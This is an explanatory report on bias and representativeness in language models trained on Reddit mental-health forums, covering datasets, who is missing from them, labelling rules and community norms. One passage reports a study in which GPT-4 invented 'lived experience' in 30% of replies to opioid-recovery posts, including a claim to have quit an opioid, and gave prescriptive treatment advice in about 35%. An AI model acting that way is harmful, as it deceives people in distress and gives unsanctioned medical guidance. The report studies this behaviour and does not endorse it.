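# Bias and Representativeness in Language Models Trained on Online Mental-Health Communities

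## How posts from mental-health forums become training data

Online mental-health communities are forums where people discuss mental distress and answer one another. Many of the largest are on Reddit, an American discussion site with 130 million daily users, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Members offer peer support, which is help from people with similar experience who are not acting as professionals. Researchers use the posts to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these models classify whether a person's writing shows signs of a condition such as depression, and others run chatbots that people can talk to about their troubles. The people who post are not representative of everyone who needs help, so a model trained on their posts may work better for some groups than for others.

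Many people now use chatbots for mental-health advice. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported doing so in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026. The figure appears to come from a survey by the research organisation RAND, reported in Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026), in which 19.2% of 1,009 young people said they had used a chatbot for this purpose. An earlier estimate, in Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025), was lower, though the two surveys may differ in more than their dates. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* puts the share at 22% of people over 18 and 13% of those under.

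RAND did not ask whether the chatbot was a therapy product or an all-purpose assistant. According to GAO, all-purpose chatbots learn from massive general collections of text, while developers of therapy chatbots say they train them on mental-health data and therapeutic techniques. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised no chatbot of either kind for mental-health care.

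### Posts, replies and upvotes

A subreddit is a section of Reddit devoted to one topic, with a name beginning "r/". Two large mental-health subreddits, r/Depression and r/Anxiety, had more than 995,000 and 609,000 members respectively at the time of *Investigating COVID-19's Impact on Mental Health*. Users post and reply, normally under pseudonyms. Readers can upvote or downvote posts and replies, and the site tends to show highly rated text first. An upvote means that a reader liked a reply, but it does not measure whether the advice was sound or helped the person who asked. Volunteer moderators also delete posts that break a subreddit's rules, so the remaining text is already a selection of what users wrote.

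### What a model learns at each stage

Training usually starts with pretraining. The model processes a stretch of text from a very large collection, much of it from the web, and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The text has no labels marking what is wise or true. The model learns which words people tend to write after others, and common phrasings affect the weights more than rare ones.

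Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. To build a detection model, researchers supply posts with labels such as "depressed" or "not depressed". For a chatbot, they supply messages with suitable replies. In instruction fine-tuning, each example also includes a written instruction. For ChatCounselor, for instance, researchers had GPT-4 condense real sessions between clients and psychologists into single exchanges, each with an instruction to answer as a counsellor would.

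Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message, with one reply in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, keeps one copy of the model frozen and trains another to favour the better reply by a wider margin than the frozen copy does. The labels can come from paid raters, another model or a cruder signal such as upvote counts, and the tuned model reflects the preferences of whoever supplied them.

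Developers of many mental-health systems skip all of this and write instructions, or prompts, for a finished commercial model, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Large Language Models in Mental Health Care* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 studies from October 2019 to December 2023. Of the 26 systems in its summary table, 20 relied on prompts alone. Anything these systems learned from forums came from the underlying model's training, before the researchers began using it.

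### Two routes into the data

Forum posts can reach a model as unlabelled text in a web collection used for pretraining, or as part of a dataset collected and labelled for mental-health work.

Outsiders know little about the web-collection route. Gordon (2023) reported in *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data* that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called the site's conversations extremely valuable to the models behind chatbots, though he said this while announcing a price for them. Reddit has since accused Anthropic in court of scraping its forums to train the chatbot Claude. A federal judge sent that case back to a California state court in March 2026 without deciding the merits, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Hua and colleagues found no base model, open or closed, with complete public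 details of its training data. So nobody outside the companies can say what share of a chatbot's training text came from r/Depression, or whether the company filtered it out, which makes it hard to establish that forum text caused a commercial chatbot's behaviour.

Purpose-built datasets are much easier to inspect. SMHD (Self-reported Mental Health Diagnoses) is a large and influential example. To build it, Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) searched an archive of Reddit posts from January 2006 to December 2017 for sentences in which users said they had a diagnosis. They counted a user as a case if the name of a condition, or a synonym, misspelling or slang term for it, appeared within 40 characters of the diagnosis phrase. They excluded users who had denied a diagnosis in similar words or had fewer than 50 posts on other subjects, which left 36,948 users across nine conditions.

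Next, the team looked for comparison users, called controls. Each control needed at least 50 posts, none of them in a mental-health subreddit or containing a mental-health term. Controls also had to resemble a diagnosed user in number of posts and choice of subreddits. The main version of SMHD keeps the 20,406 diagnosed users for whom the team found at least nine controls each, with 335,952 controls in all. Finally, the team deleted every mental-health post by the diagnosed users, so that a model has to work from their posts on other topics.

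Cohan and colleagues checked 900 matches by hand, and about 96% did report the diagnosis in question. This check tested the search patterns but not the diagnoses themselves, which no clinician confirmed, so the labels record only self-disclosure. Someone who writes in r/Depression every night but never mentions a diagnosis is neither a case nor a control under the rules, so a model trained on SMHD has none of that person's posts in its training data. The groups are also very uneven in size, with 14,139 users in the depression group and 598 in the eating disorder group.

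The Reddit Mental Health Dataset labels posts more loosely, by the subreddit they appeared in, because the posts carry no diagnoses. Low, Rumker and colleagues built it to track how discussion in support groups changed in the first months of COVID-19 (*Natural Language Processing Reveals Vulnerable Mental Health Support Groups*, 2020). It contains posts by 826,961 users from 28 subreddits between 2018 and 2020. Fifteen of the subreddits concern particular problems (such as r/schizophrenia, r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch), two cover mental health broadly, and eleven are unrelated to mental health (such as r/jokes and r/personalfinance).

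For each of the fifteen specific subreddits, the team trained a model to tell its posts from a mixture of the others. A simple linear model reached an average F1 score of 0.85. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are true.) One word that pointed the model towards r/autism was "son", presumably because parents write there about their children. In *Privacy Aware Question-Answering System for Online Mental Health Risk Assessment*, Chhikara, Pasupulety and colleagues (2023) later fine-tuned models on the same data to screen users for risk, with posts from the broad mental-health subreddits as the positive class. Their sample positive post is by someone fed up with a mother they describe as schizophrenic. The models still scored as high as 0.96, because the score measures agreement with the labels, which are based on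 where a person posted and not on whether that person is ill.

The practice continues in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026), which offers four datasets covering suicidal thoughts, bipolar disorder and mental disorder in general, labelled partly by subreddit and partly by what users said about themselves. Hasan and Saquer report F1 scores of roughly 0.93 to 0.99 and near-perfect agreement between human annotators. But the healthy comparison posts in the general dataset come from subreddits like r/politics, r/sports and r/bicycletouring, and they average 12 pronouns each, compared with 36 in the mental-health posts. A model can score very well on this dataset by telling personal confession from talk about the news. Hasan and Saquer argue that a variety of comparison topics guards against such shortcuts. This seems only partly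 right, because posts on those topics don't look much like what a troubled person would write elsewhere. The datasets for suicidal thoughts and bipolar disorder are harder because their negative examples include posts from other mental-health forums.

Building a new dataset is harder now than it was for these teams. Cohan and Low both used Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. Under the terms in Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access*, only Reddit moderators can now use the archive. Academics can apply to an approved programme, described in OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, and large companies have to pay.

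### Why researchers use forums anyway

Conversations between patients and clinicians are scarce as training data because they are private, the law restricts who may share them, and experts charge for labelling. SMHD contains about 4.4 million forum posts, while D4 contains 1,339 expert-reviewed dialogues about depression, and the set behind ChatCounselor began as 260 counselling interviews. Low and colleagues write that Reddit is useful because its data are public and immediate and reach back over years, and because people who write anonymously describe vulnerable experiences in their own words.

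Research in this field therefore relies heavily on social media. Hua and colleagues counted 36 datasets in the 34 studies they examined. Twenty came from platforms such as Reddit, Twitter and Weibo, and eleven from more controlled settings such as counselling and interviews. Only eight datasets were explicitly described as having experts among their reviewers, and fourteen came with no information about the reviewers' experience. Hua and colleagues think the users in the social-media datasets very likely do not represent the people at risk, and they note that descriptions of those users were lacking. Their count stops in 2023 and covers published research, so it is not evidence about what companies use to train their chatbots.

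### Detecting distress and talking about it

Mental-health forums supply datasets built for both detection models and dialogue systems. A detection model takes in a post, or a person's whole posting history, and returns a label. Most of the measured differences between groups concern detection. A dialogue system writes a reply that somebody in distress will read. Alongside the detection datasets, the review lists a counselling dataset of 9,501 question-and-answer pairs from Reddit, and a dataset of about 10,000 exchanges from Reddit and the peer-support platform TalkLife for training models to reply with empathy.

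The distinction between the two is also becoming less clear. In *Mental-LLM*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned general language models on several social-media datasets at once, covering stress, depression and suicide risk. On balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the condition, their best models beat the best-prompted GPT-4, a model at least 150 times larger, by 4.8%. The researchers envisage using one model for many purposes, from public-health monitoring to personal chatbots and daily counselling, but warn that known racial and gender gaps are an obstacle to deployment.

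Even a chatbot that never outputs a label has to recognise distress before it can respond to it. If a user describes despair in words that the model does not connect with despair, the chatbot may never give the careful reply that its developers prepared for a crisis. This is the main reason that findings about detection models matter for chatbots. An error gap in a detection model is grounds for testing chatbots for the same gap, but the numbers may not carry over, because a chatbot can ask a follow-up question, which a detection model cannot, and can give bad advice even when it recognises distress.

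### Bias, representativeness, generalisation and fairness

Writers on this subject often use bias, representativeness, generalisation and fairness interchangeably. Bias is consistent error in one direction, rather than random error, as when a model keeps underestimating distress in one group. Selection bias is bias that comes from who or what got into the data. Representativeness is how closely a dataset's make-up matches the population the model is meant for. Generalisation is how well a model works on people, places or times that its training data did not cover. Fairness concerns how a model's errors fall on different groups. One common test of fairness, equalised odds, requires the model to flag the same share of people in distress in every group, and to wrongly flag the same share of people not in distress in every group.

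A representative dataset can still produce unequal errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a tenth of a population belongs to group B and the rest to group A, and that a dataset of 10,000 people matches this, with 9,000 from A and 1,000 from B. A fifth of each group is in distress, which makes 1,800 people in A and 200 in B. People in A mostly write that they feel hopeless, while people in B mostly write about headaches and exhaustion. The model is trained for overall accuracy, which depends mainly on A. Suppose it then finds 1,620 of the 1,800 distressed people in A (90%) but only 100 of the 200 in B (50%). Its overall detection rate is 86%, which hides the much lower rate for B.

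A developer could respond by collecting more examples from B until the two groups are equal in number. The dataset would then no longer be representative, but the model might well become fairer. It could still generalise poorly. Even if it satisfied equalised odds on Reddit, it could miss most cases, at the same rate in both groups, in a clinic, where patients answer a doctor's questions instead of writing to strangers.

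## Who writes in these communities and who is missing

A person with depression may go through as many as six steps before their posts enter a training dataset: having the condition, going online, using a platform such as Reddit, joining a mental-health community there, posting in it, and stating that they have a diagnosis. Not every dataset requires all six. People in SMHD didn't have to join a support forum, and people in Low's dataset didn't have to name an illness. But with any method, people drop out at several steps, and some groups drop out more than others.

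### How small gaps multiply

In this invented example, 10,000 people have depression, and 2,000 of them belong to a minority group. Each percentage in brackets is the share of people from the previous step who reach that step.

| Step | Everyone else | Minority group | Minority's share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have depression | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Are online | 8,000 (100%) | 1,800 (90%) | 18% |
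| Use the platform | 3,200 (40%) | 360 (20%) | 10% |
| Join a community | 1,600 (50%) | 126 (35%) | 7% |
| Post there | 800 (50%) | 50 (40%) | 6% |
| Name their diagnosis | 400 (50%) | 15 (30%) | 3.6% |

Members of the minority are at least half as likely as others to pass each step, but only about 15% as likely to pass all of them and become authors in the dataset, so their share falls from 20% to 3.6%. In general, if a group makes up a share *p* of the people with a condition, and its members are *r* times as likely as others to pass all the steps, its share of the authors is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). Here that is 0.03 / 0.83.

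The percentages can be multiplied because each covers only the people who passed the previous step. Real figures of that kind are hard to find. Surveys mostly cover one step at a time among the general public, and a 70-year-old who has already found Reddit may be as keen to post as a 20-year-old. So the evidence can show which groups a step favors, and sometimes by how much, but not the combined effect of all the steps for people with depression.

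### Who uses Reddit

The Pew Research Center survey report *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) found that 26% of US adults used Reddit, up from 18% in 2021. Men were more likely to use it than women, and adults under 30 were far more likely to use it than older adults. About 40% of college graduates used it, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school education or less.

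Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit* has a fuller breakdown. The table is undated, but its totals match Pew's results for 2021.

| Group of US adults | Share using Reddit |
|---|---|
| Men / women | 23% / 12% |
| Aged 18–29 / 30–49 / 50–64 / 65 and over | 36% / 22% / 10% / 3% |
| White / Black / Hispanic | 17% / 17% / 14% |
| High school or less / some college / college graduate | 9% / 20% / 26% |
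| Income under $30,000 / over $75,000 | 10% / 26% |

Reddit grew at every level of education between the two surveys, but the relative gap hardly moved. In both years the least educated group was a little over a third as likely as graduates to use the site. (Pew changed from phone interviews to a mixture of web, mail and phone after 2021, so part of the apparent growth may come from the method.)

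Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put the share at 45% in the summer of 2025, too far above Pew's figure for sampling error to explain. Verasight recruits part of its panel online, which probably selects for people who use a lot of websites. Pew mails invitations to random addresses and accepts answers on paper, so its lower figure is probably closer to the truth, although only 29% of those it approached took part.

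Pew's figures also cover only American adults, which leaves out teenagers and everyone in other countries. Pew weights its sample to match people living outside institutions, so its results don't represent people in psychiatric hospitals, nursing homes or prisons.

The people who write about depression on a platform may not resemble its users as a whole. X, formerly Twitter, leans male too. Gottfried and Park found that 15% of American men and 6% of women visited it daily in 2025. Yet two Twitter datasets on depression, CLPsych and Multitask, over-represent women. Both datasets are older than the survey, and Twitter's users may have changed since. But depression is more common among women, and women may also be more willing to write about it. These differences could easily outweigh the larger number of men on the platform. The same may be true of Reddit's depression forums.

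### Joining, staying and posting

Nearly four in ten US adults belong to an online community, according to *Online Community and Connection in America* (Anderson, 2026). That figure includes Facebook groups, video games and fan forums, so it is only a rough guide to who joins a forum about depression. Among adults under 30, 48% belong to an online community, a larger share than among older people, according to *Pew survey finds online communities offer connection, but many users leave* (2026).

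Sidoti (2026), in *LGBTQ Americans Stand Out for Being Part of Online Communities*, found that LGBTQ adults were more likely than others to belong to online communities. The shares were 49% and 35%, according to *LGBTQ adults more likely to find community online, Pew survey finds* (2026). If mental-health forums follow the same pattern, LGBTQ people are overrepresented in their text.

About a third of US adults have left an online community, usually because they lost interest, and younger adults are more likely to have left (Gottfried, 2026, *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*). Some LGBTQ adults leave over harassment, according to Sidoti. Leaving early can keep a person out of a dataset, because researchers often set a minimum number of posts. Cohan's team required 50, while *MindSET* (Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues, 2025), a newer Reddit dataset covering seven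 conditions, uses a lower minimum of 35. The diagnosed users in MindSET still average well over 200 posts and comments each, so the data come mainly from people who have written a lot.

There is little evidence about who posts and who only reads. Posting requires some confidence in written English and enough energy to compose a message, and severe depression can take that energy away. It also requires a willingness to be seen, which is why some people use throwaway accounts, created for a few sensitive posts and then abandoned. *I Haven't Been Diagnosed, but I Should Be* (Rutter, Howard and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2014 study of Reddit by De Choudhury and De, in which people disclosed more about their mental health from throwaway accounts.

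The rules for building datasets can exclude or mislabel people who use throwaway accounts. A throwaway account with three posts fails the 50-post minimum, so its owner does not count as a case. If that person wrote about mental health only from the throwaway, their main account could qualify as a healthy control.

### Naming the diagnosis

Researchers who label users by self-disclosure decide who counts as ill from the wording of posts. Mankarious and colleagues accept "I was officially diagnosed with depression by my doctor" but not "I think I might have depression". This rule reduces false cases, and it would do little harm to representativeness if people with a formal diagnosis were much more ill than people who only suspect they have the condition.

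For depression, Rutter and colleagues found that they are not. They surveyed 1,123 American Twitter users and more than 2,200 students at a Midwestern university. Participants said whether a clinician had ever diagnosed them with each of a list of disorders, and one possible answer was "No, but I should be". They also filled in standard symptom questionnaires. The one for depression was based on the PHQ-9, a widely used nine-question measure of depression severity, scored from 0 to 27.

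Twitter users with a depression diagnosis scored 12.13 on average, and undiagnosed users who thought they should have one scored 11.98. Those who simply answered no scored 5.85. Among the students, undiagnosed people who thought they should have a diagnosis scored higher than those who had one, 11.59 against 10.58. Rutter and colleagues suggest that stigma or difficulty in getting care may explain this.

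The two surveys also indicate roughly how many people the rule leaves out. Among respondents who either had a diagnosis of depression or thought they should, 30% of the students and 12% of the Twitter users had no diagnosis.

The match was weaker for some other conditions. In the Twitter sample, people with a diagnosis of panic disorder or social anxiety had clearly worse symptoms than people who only thought they should have one, and scores on the mania questionnaire did not distinguish people with a bipolar diagnosis from people without one. No clinician interviewed the participants in either sample, and people can more easily disclose a diagnosis in a confidential survey than on Reddit. Still, the results for depression give good reason to doubt that a formal diagnosis separates ill people from well ones.

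Access to care partly determines who has a diagnosis to report. Rutter and colleagues note that mental disorders often go undetected in young adults and in sexual, gender, racial and ethnic minorities. A dataset that relies on users stating their diagnosis will therefore tend to miss members of these groups, even if they post as much as anyone else.

Some people without a diagnosis may also be mislabeled. eRisk is a long-running series of research competitions on detecting illness early from Reddit posts. Its first depression dataset had 137 depressed users and 755 controls, and the controls included people who posted in r/Depression without stating a diagnosis, according to *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026). Some were presumably worried relatives, who make useful test cases. Others may have been depressed people who had never seen a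 doctor, and training on this dataset pushes a model to classify them as not depressed.

### Evidence for particular groups

**Older adults** are missing mostly because few of them use Reddit. Roughly a fifth of American adults are 65 or over, but at 2021 usage rates they made up only 3% or 4% of Reddit's American adult users. Some use little or no social media at all. In 2021, only 49% of people over 65 used YouTube, compared with 95% of those under 30. The older people who do write on Reddit are probably not typical of their age group, so giving their posts extra weight would only partly correct the gap.

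Whether people use the platform at all seems to matter much less for **Black and Hispanic Americans**. In 2021, Black and white adults were equally likely to use Reddit, and Hispanic adults were only slightly less likely. If Black people are scarce in a Reddit dataset on depression, the cause is more likely a later step, such as who joins support forums or who has a diagnosis to report. Advertising a study to more Black Reddit users would do little good if the study then excluded them for having no diagnosis to report.

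**Speakers of other languages** may find few people to talk to on English-speaking forums, and researchers often remove what they do write. Mankarious and colleagues used a language detector to find and delete everything that was not in English, which removed about 3% of the controls' posts and a smaller share of the diagnosed users' posts. Most people who would write in another language never posted in these subreddits, so these percentages don't measure how many people the dataset misses. The research literature also leans towards English, which was the language of the data in 76% of the 201 studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed, followed by Chinese at 14% and Arabic at 3.5%.

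There is less direct evidence about **people outside North America and Europe**, because the Pew surveys cover only the United States. Published studies suggest that these people are scarce in the data. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a review of depression detection, found that most studies focused on users in the United States and Europe. Researchers do not necessarily study users in their own country. Authors based in India contributed to 32 of the studies in Bleuze's review, but none of the six languages the review names is Indian. Thai, the most common of the six after Chinese and Arabic, has four studies.

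**People with severe illness** are unlikely to post during their worst periods, when they may be in hospital or too ill to write. Even a dataset with the right number of people with schizophrenia would probably contain mostly what they write when they are relatively well. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024) lists only 1,331 users with schizophrenia in SMHD, less than a tenth of the size of SMHD's depression group. Because schizophrenia is far rarer than depression, this difference alone does not show that people with schizophrenia are less likely to get into the data. Researchers have also studied schizophrenia less. In Bleuze's review, 74% of studies looked at depression and 5.5% at schizophrenia and related disorders, and MindSET does not cover schizophrenia at all.

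For **people with low literacy**, the nearest available measure is schooling, and the gap in Reddit use between college graduates and people with no college education is among the largest that Pew reports. This gap probably understates how underrepresented they are in the datasets, because someone who reads with difficulty may use Reddit for its videos and pictures without ever writing the long posts that datasets consist of.

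### What published studies report about their authors

Researchers could correct for some of these gaps if they knew who had written the posts. Two reviews show that researchers seldom know this, or at least seldom report it.

Cao and colleagues examined 47 studies published after 2010. Twitter supplied the data in 63.8% of them (or 68%, based on their count of 32 studies), and over 90% used English-language content. About 80% relied on non-probability samples, in which each person's chance of being selected is unknown. A typical example is collecting every user who tweets a certain phrase. A larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias, so even a huge sample of this kind can fail to represent anyone beyond the people who use that phrase.

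A larger review by Bleuze and colleagues (*JMIR AI*, August 2026) covers more recent work, with 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental illness. Two-thirds relied on social media or forum posts. Reddit was now the most common source, used in 36% of all the studies, ahead of Twitter at 22%. The two reviews used different criteria, so they do not prove a trend, but they suggest that the particular traits of Reddit's users now matter more to this field than those of Twitter's users.

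Only 43 of the 201 studies (21%) reported any demographic information about the people in their data. Age appeared in 17%, sex or gender in 16%, race, ethnicity or cultural background in 5.5%, and education in 4.5%. Most studies (61%) did not give the number of people, so a reader cannot tell whether 10,000 posts came from 10,000 authors or from 200. Nearly half of the studies of English text did not state the language.

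The rate for forum studies alone may be lower, because about a third of the studies in the review used interviews, therapy transcripts or similar material, for which researchers recruit participants and can ask their age. More studies mentioned unrepresentative data as a concern (52) than described their participants (43). Many researchers evidently know about the problem but lack the information to measure it.

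Both reviews included only papers written in English. Researchers who study Portuguese or Japanese forums may well publish in those languages, so English data probably makes up a somewhat smaller share of the whole literature than it does in either review.

### Guessing who the authors are

Reddit users write under pseudonyms and do not have to give their sex or ethnicity, so researchers have no record of users' demographics to compare a dataset with. One person may have several accounts, so even the number of authors is uncertain.

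Some researchers try to infer the missing demographic information. Owen and colleagues list a 2019 study that automatically inferred the gender, ethnicity and location of 48,000 American Twitter users. Names, photographs and stated locations can help with this, but a Reddit account usually has none of them. Researchers studying Reddit can instead search for users who mention their age or sex in a post, or train a model to guess from writing style. Users who mention these details are a self-selected group. Guesses from style work best for people whose writing fits the patterns the model has learned for their group, and a tool with only two gender categories will misclassify every non-binary person.

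Even a tool that guesses people's group fairly accurately can badly misrepresent a small group. In the invented population described earlier, a tenth of people belong to group B. If a tool guesses correctly for 90% of the people in each group, then out of 10,000 people it correctly assigns 900 of the 1,000 members of B, but it also puts 900 of the 9,000 members of A into B. B then appears to make up 18% of the population instead of 10%, and half of the people assigned to it actually belong to A.

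This also affects any test of fairness. The detection rate is 70% among people assigned to B, halfway between the two groups' true rates, and 89.5% among those assigned to A, so a true gap of 40 points appears to be less than 20. The calculation assumes that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to those of the detection model. If members of B who write like members of A are both easier to detect and more likely to be assigned to A, the measured gap could be larger than this, or even larger than the true one. Researchers who use inferred demographics therefore need to report the inference's error rate for each group.

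### People whom clinics miss

Despite these gaps, forums can include people whom clinic records miss. Rutter and colleagues point out that stigma, shame and worries about confidentiality keep some people away from professional help, and that some of them turn to social media instead. Cost and distance keep others away. Owen and colleagues describe a study that looked for first-year university students who mentioned symptoms of depression on Facebook, then screened those who were willing. These students were more than twice as likely to be at risk of depression, yet they were reluctant to seek help in person. A dataset made from clinic records would probably have missed many of them.

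Clinical data also have serious gaps. Malgaroli, Hull and colleagues (2023) reviewed 102 studies of conversations between patients and the people treating or assessing them in *Natural language processing for mental health interventions*, which excluded social media. They too found unrepresentative samples and little diversity of language. They also note that clinicians are especially scarce in rural areas and developing countries, so there are fewer conversations to record there. One of the most used clinical datasets, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, consists of interviews with American military veterans and with volunteers who answered online advertisements in California. Of the ten studies in Bleuze's review that used electronic health records, only two drew on more than one site.

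Forums and clinics therefore miss different people, and forums probably reach some groups better than clinics do. LGBTQ adults and young adults are among those whose disorders often go undetected, and both groups join online communities at higher rates than other adults. Mankarious and colleagues give this as a reason to use social media, which they say may reach people who don't use traditional services.

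The usual labelling rule, which relies on statements of diagnosis, works against that advantage, including in MindSET. It misses people who have avoided doctors because of cost or shame, since they have no diagnosis to report. Datasets labelled by subreddit, such as Low's, include these people, but their labels are looser.

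## How community norms and data filters change what a model sees

Two forums with the same members could produce different training data if their norms differ. One might forbid advice about medication, so people mostly tell their own stories, while members of the other might often compare doses. Researchers then download the text and usually filter out most of it, which further changes what a model learns from.

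### Written rules and unwritten ones

Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, listed the norms for replies in five subreddits where people discuss recovery from opioid use. The subreddits had 42 written rules in total. The team excluded those that didn't concern text replies and sorted the rest into six groups. Under these rules, replies should not prescribe treatment, go off topic, reveal anyone's identity, stigmatise people, help anyone buy drugs or advertise anything.

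To identify unwritten norms, the team used votes on replies to 50 posts, chosen because their replies had very different scores (upvotes minus downvotes). Two coders compared the highest- and lowest-scored reply to each post and noted why members might have preferred one of them. The team also collected norms from 61 earlier articles. The resulting list favours replies that draw on lived experience, use the community's slang, acknowledge the person's struggle and don't overwhelm someone in distress with information. The coders had to guess at the voters' reasons, so the norms inferred from votes are less certain than the written rules.

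When a community bans prescribing treatment, moderators delete replies that recommend a dose, and members who know the rule don't write them. A model trained on the remaining text is not exposed to the dangerous replies or the reason for deleting them.

Some norms, such as sharing lived experience, also make sense only for people. Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 17,341 posts from these subreddits, and another model judged the answers against the list of norms. In 30% of the answers, GPT-4 shared "lived experience" that it had necessarily made up, including a claim to have come off an opioid medication. About 35% broke the rule against prescriptive guidance. The team prompted GPT-4 but did not train it on the forums, so these results don't show where either behavior came from.

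### Differences between communities

People also use different forums for different purposes. In *Participant behavior and community response in online mental health communities*, Morini, Sansoni and colleagues (2024) studied 3.4 million posts from 67 mental-health subreddits between 2018 and 2022. Some subreddits let users tag a post with its purpose, such as "need advice" or "vent". The team trained a classifier on 67,876 tagged posts, used it to label the others and dropped low-confidence predictions. Of the labelled posts, 49% were requests for support, 36% were venting, 8% were offers of help and 7% were progress updates, though these shares varied greatly by condition.

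| Communities about | Seeking support | Venting |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep disorders | 72% | 18% |
| Addiction, anxiety, and neurodevelopmental conditions such as ADHD | 59% | 25% |
| Depression, personality disorders, schizophrenia | 45% | 41% |
| Trauma, obsessive-compulsive disorder | 39% | 48% |
| Sexual dysfunction | 37% | 30% |
| Dissociative, eating and bipolar disorders | 22% | 62% |

Someone asking how to sleep wants suggestions, but someone who is venting may want only sympathy. Training data drawn mainly from sleep forums would presumably contain far more practical advice than data drawn from bipolar forums. Comment length also varied, averaging 73 words in trauma communities, 43 in schizophrenia communities and 38 in addiction communities.

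Forums about the same illness can differ in the treatments their members discuss. *Comparing Health Forums* (Guimarães, Terolli and Weikum, 2021) compares Reddit with two dedicated health sites, Health Boards (American) and Patient (British). In discussions of depression, Patient members mentioned cognitive behavioural therapy up to twice as often as members of the other two sites, and Health Boards members talked more about drugs. The average dose mentioned for the antidepressant Lexapro was 29.9 mg on Health Boards and 17.5 mg on Patient. Guimarães and colleagues suggest that the two health sites reflect medical practice in their countries.

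That may be right, but the doses on Health Boards had a standard deviation of 76 mg, and the software matched each number to the nearest drug name, so a few wrong matches could have raised the average. The study also found far less talk of drugs on Reddit than on either health site. For depression, the gap is so large (a frequency of 0.0001 on Reddit and 0.51 on Health Boards) that the counting method may be partly responsible, but Reddit was also lower for diabetes and high blood pressure.

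### Stigma and harmful advice

Members of the opioid forums sometimes jokingly call one another "addicts". The US National Institute on Drug Abuse considers this word stigmatising, along with "clean" and "user". The joke may be harmless between people who share the experience, but a model learns the word without learning who can say it to whom. GPT-4 used community terms, including these three, in 80% of its answers. Even so, the judging model rated 71% of the answers as meeting the norm against stigma.

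A forum's norms can also be dangerous in themselves. Some online communities promote disordered eating and encourage behaviour that a doctor would treat as a symptom. Moderation and voting can then fail as safeguards, because moderators may share the community's aims and the highest-scored reply may be the most harmful one. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on Reddit votes in *LLUMI*, warn that votes from a community that rewards harmful behaviour could reinforce that behaviour in a model.

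Searching by topic would not keep out text that rejects recovery from eating disorders, since people in recovery use many of the same words. Dropping everything about eating disorders would avoid the danger, but it would leave the model with little training data on how to help people who have them. Researchers have to look at how a community behaves before they use its votes. Kim and colleagues chose r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, partly because it has strict moderation and strong norms against judging people.

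### Posts that nobody answers

A dialogue system learns from pairs of messages and replies, so a post without a reply usually contributes nothing. Researchers often cite the finding that about 35% of posts on health subreddits go unanswered, which comes from Guimarães and colleagues' study of four subreddits on depression, diabetes and blood pressure up to April 2020. They warned readers not to overinterpret the figure. More than 90% of the threads came from r/Depression, so it mostly describes that forum.

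Morini and colleagues found a lower share, with roughly 23.5% of posts across their 67 subreddits receiving no comments. Depression forums are probably the main reason for the difference. They received about three comments per post, the fewest of the 13 categories, while forums on addiction and neurodevelopmental conditions received about ten. A dataset of replies drawn evenly from all these forums would therefore lose a larger share of posts about depression than of other posts.

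A post's purpose had little effect on whether it received a comment, except when the post offered help. Posts seeking support had an 82% chance of at least one comment, compared with 78% for those sharing progress, 77% for those venting and 39% for those offering help. Keeping only posts with replies would cut the share of posts offering help from 8% of the data to about 4% and leave the rest of the mix almost unchanged.

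Unanswered posts may also differ from answered ones in their titles. *Does Social Support Expressed in Post Titles Elicit Comments* (2020) cites earlier research showing that a post's title influences whether Reddit users vote or comment on it. A person too exhausted to think of a good title may get no answer, even if the post itself describes their problem clearly.

Replies may also affect what people write later. Morini and colleagues compared posts that had received comments with similar posts that had not, matching them by the post's purpose, the type of community and the user's history. Users who received a comment were 17 percentage points more likely to comment again. Matching cannot rule out every other difference, such as how well the post was written. But if the effect is real, people who get no replies are more likely to stop posting, and so less likely to reach the minimum number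 of posts that datasets like SMHD require.

### What each collection filter drops

*Reddit as a "Safe Space"*, a study of what people discuss in depression and anxiety forums, found 123 subreddits through a search by name and kept 16. It excluded forums that had fewer than 1,000 members, were inactive, consisted mainly of pictures or links, or served a single country or another specific condition such as bipolar disorder. Without the national forums, the sample probably has less about particular health systems. The study then took the latest 1,000 posts from each forum. In a forum as busy as r/Depression, those posts cover a few days, so a single upsetting news story could skew that forum's whole sample.

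Keyword filters keep posts that contain words from a list, such as "depressed" or "therapist". They drop people who describe the same distress in other words, including those who write about headaches and exhaustion. Some researchers do the opposite. *Algorithmic Classification of Psychiatric Disorder–Related Spontaneous Communication* removed posts whose text revealed which subreddit they came from, so that a model couldn't just rely on the name of the illness. This makes the test harder, but it removes the people who speak most openly about their condition.

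Language filters can also delete English that the software fails to recognise, especially in short posts or posts that mix two languages.

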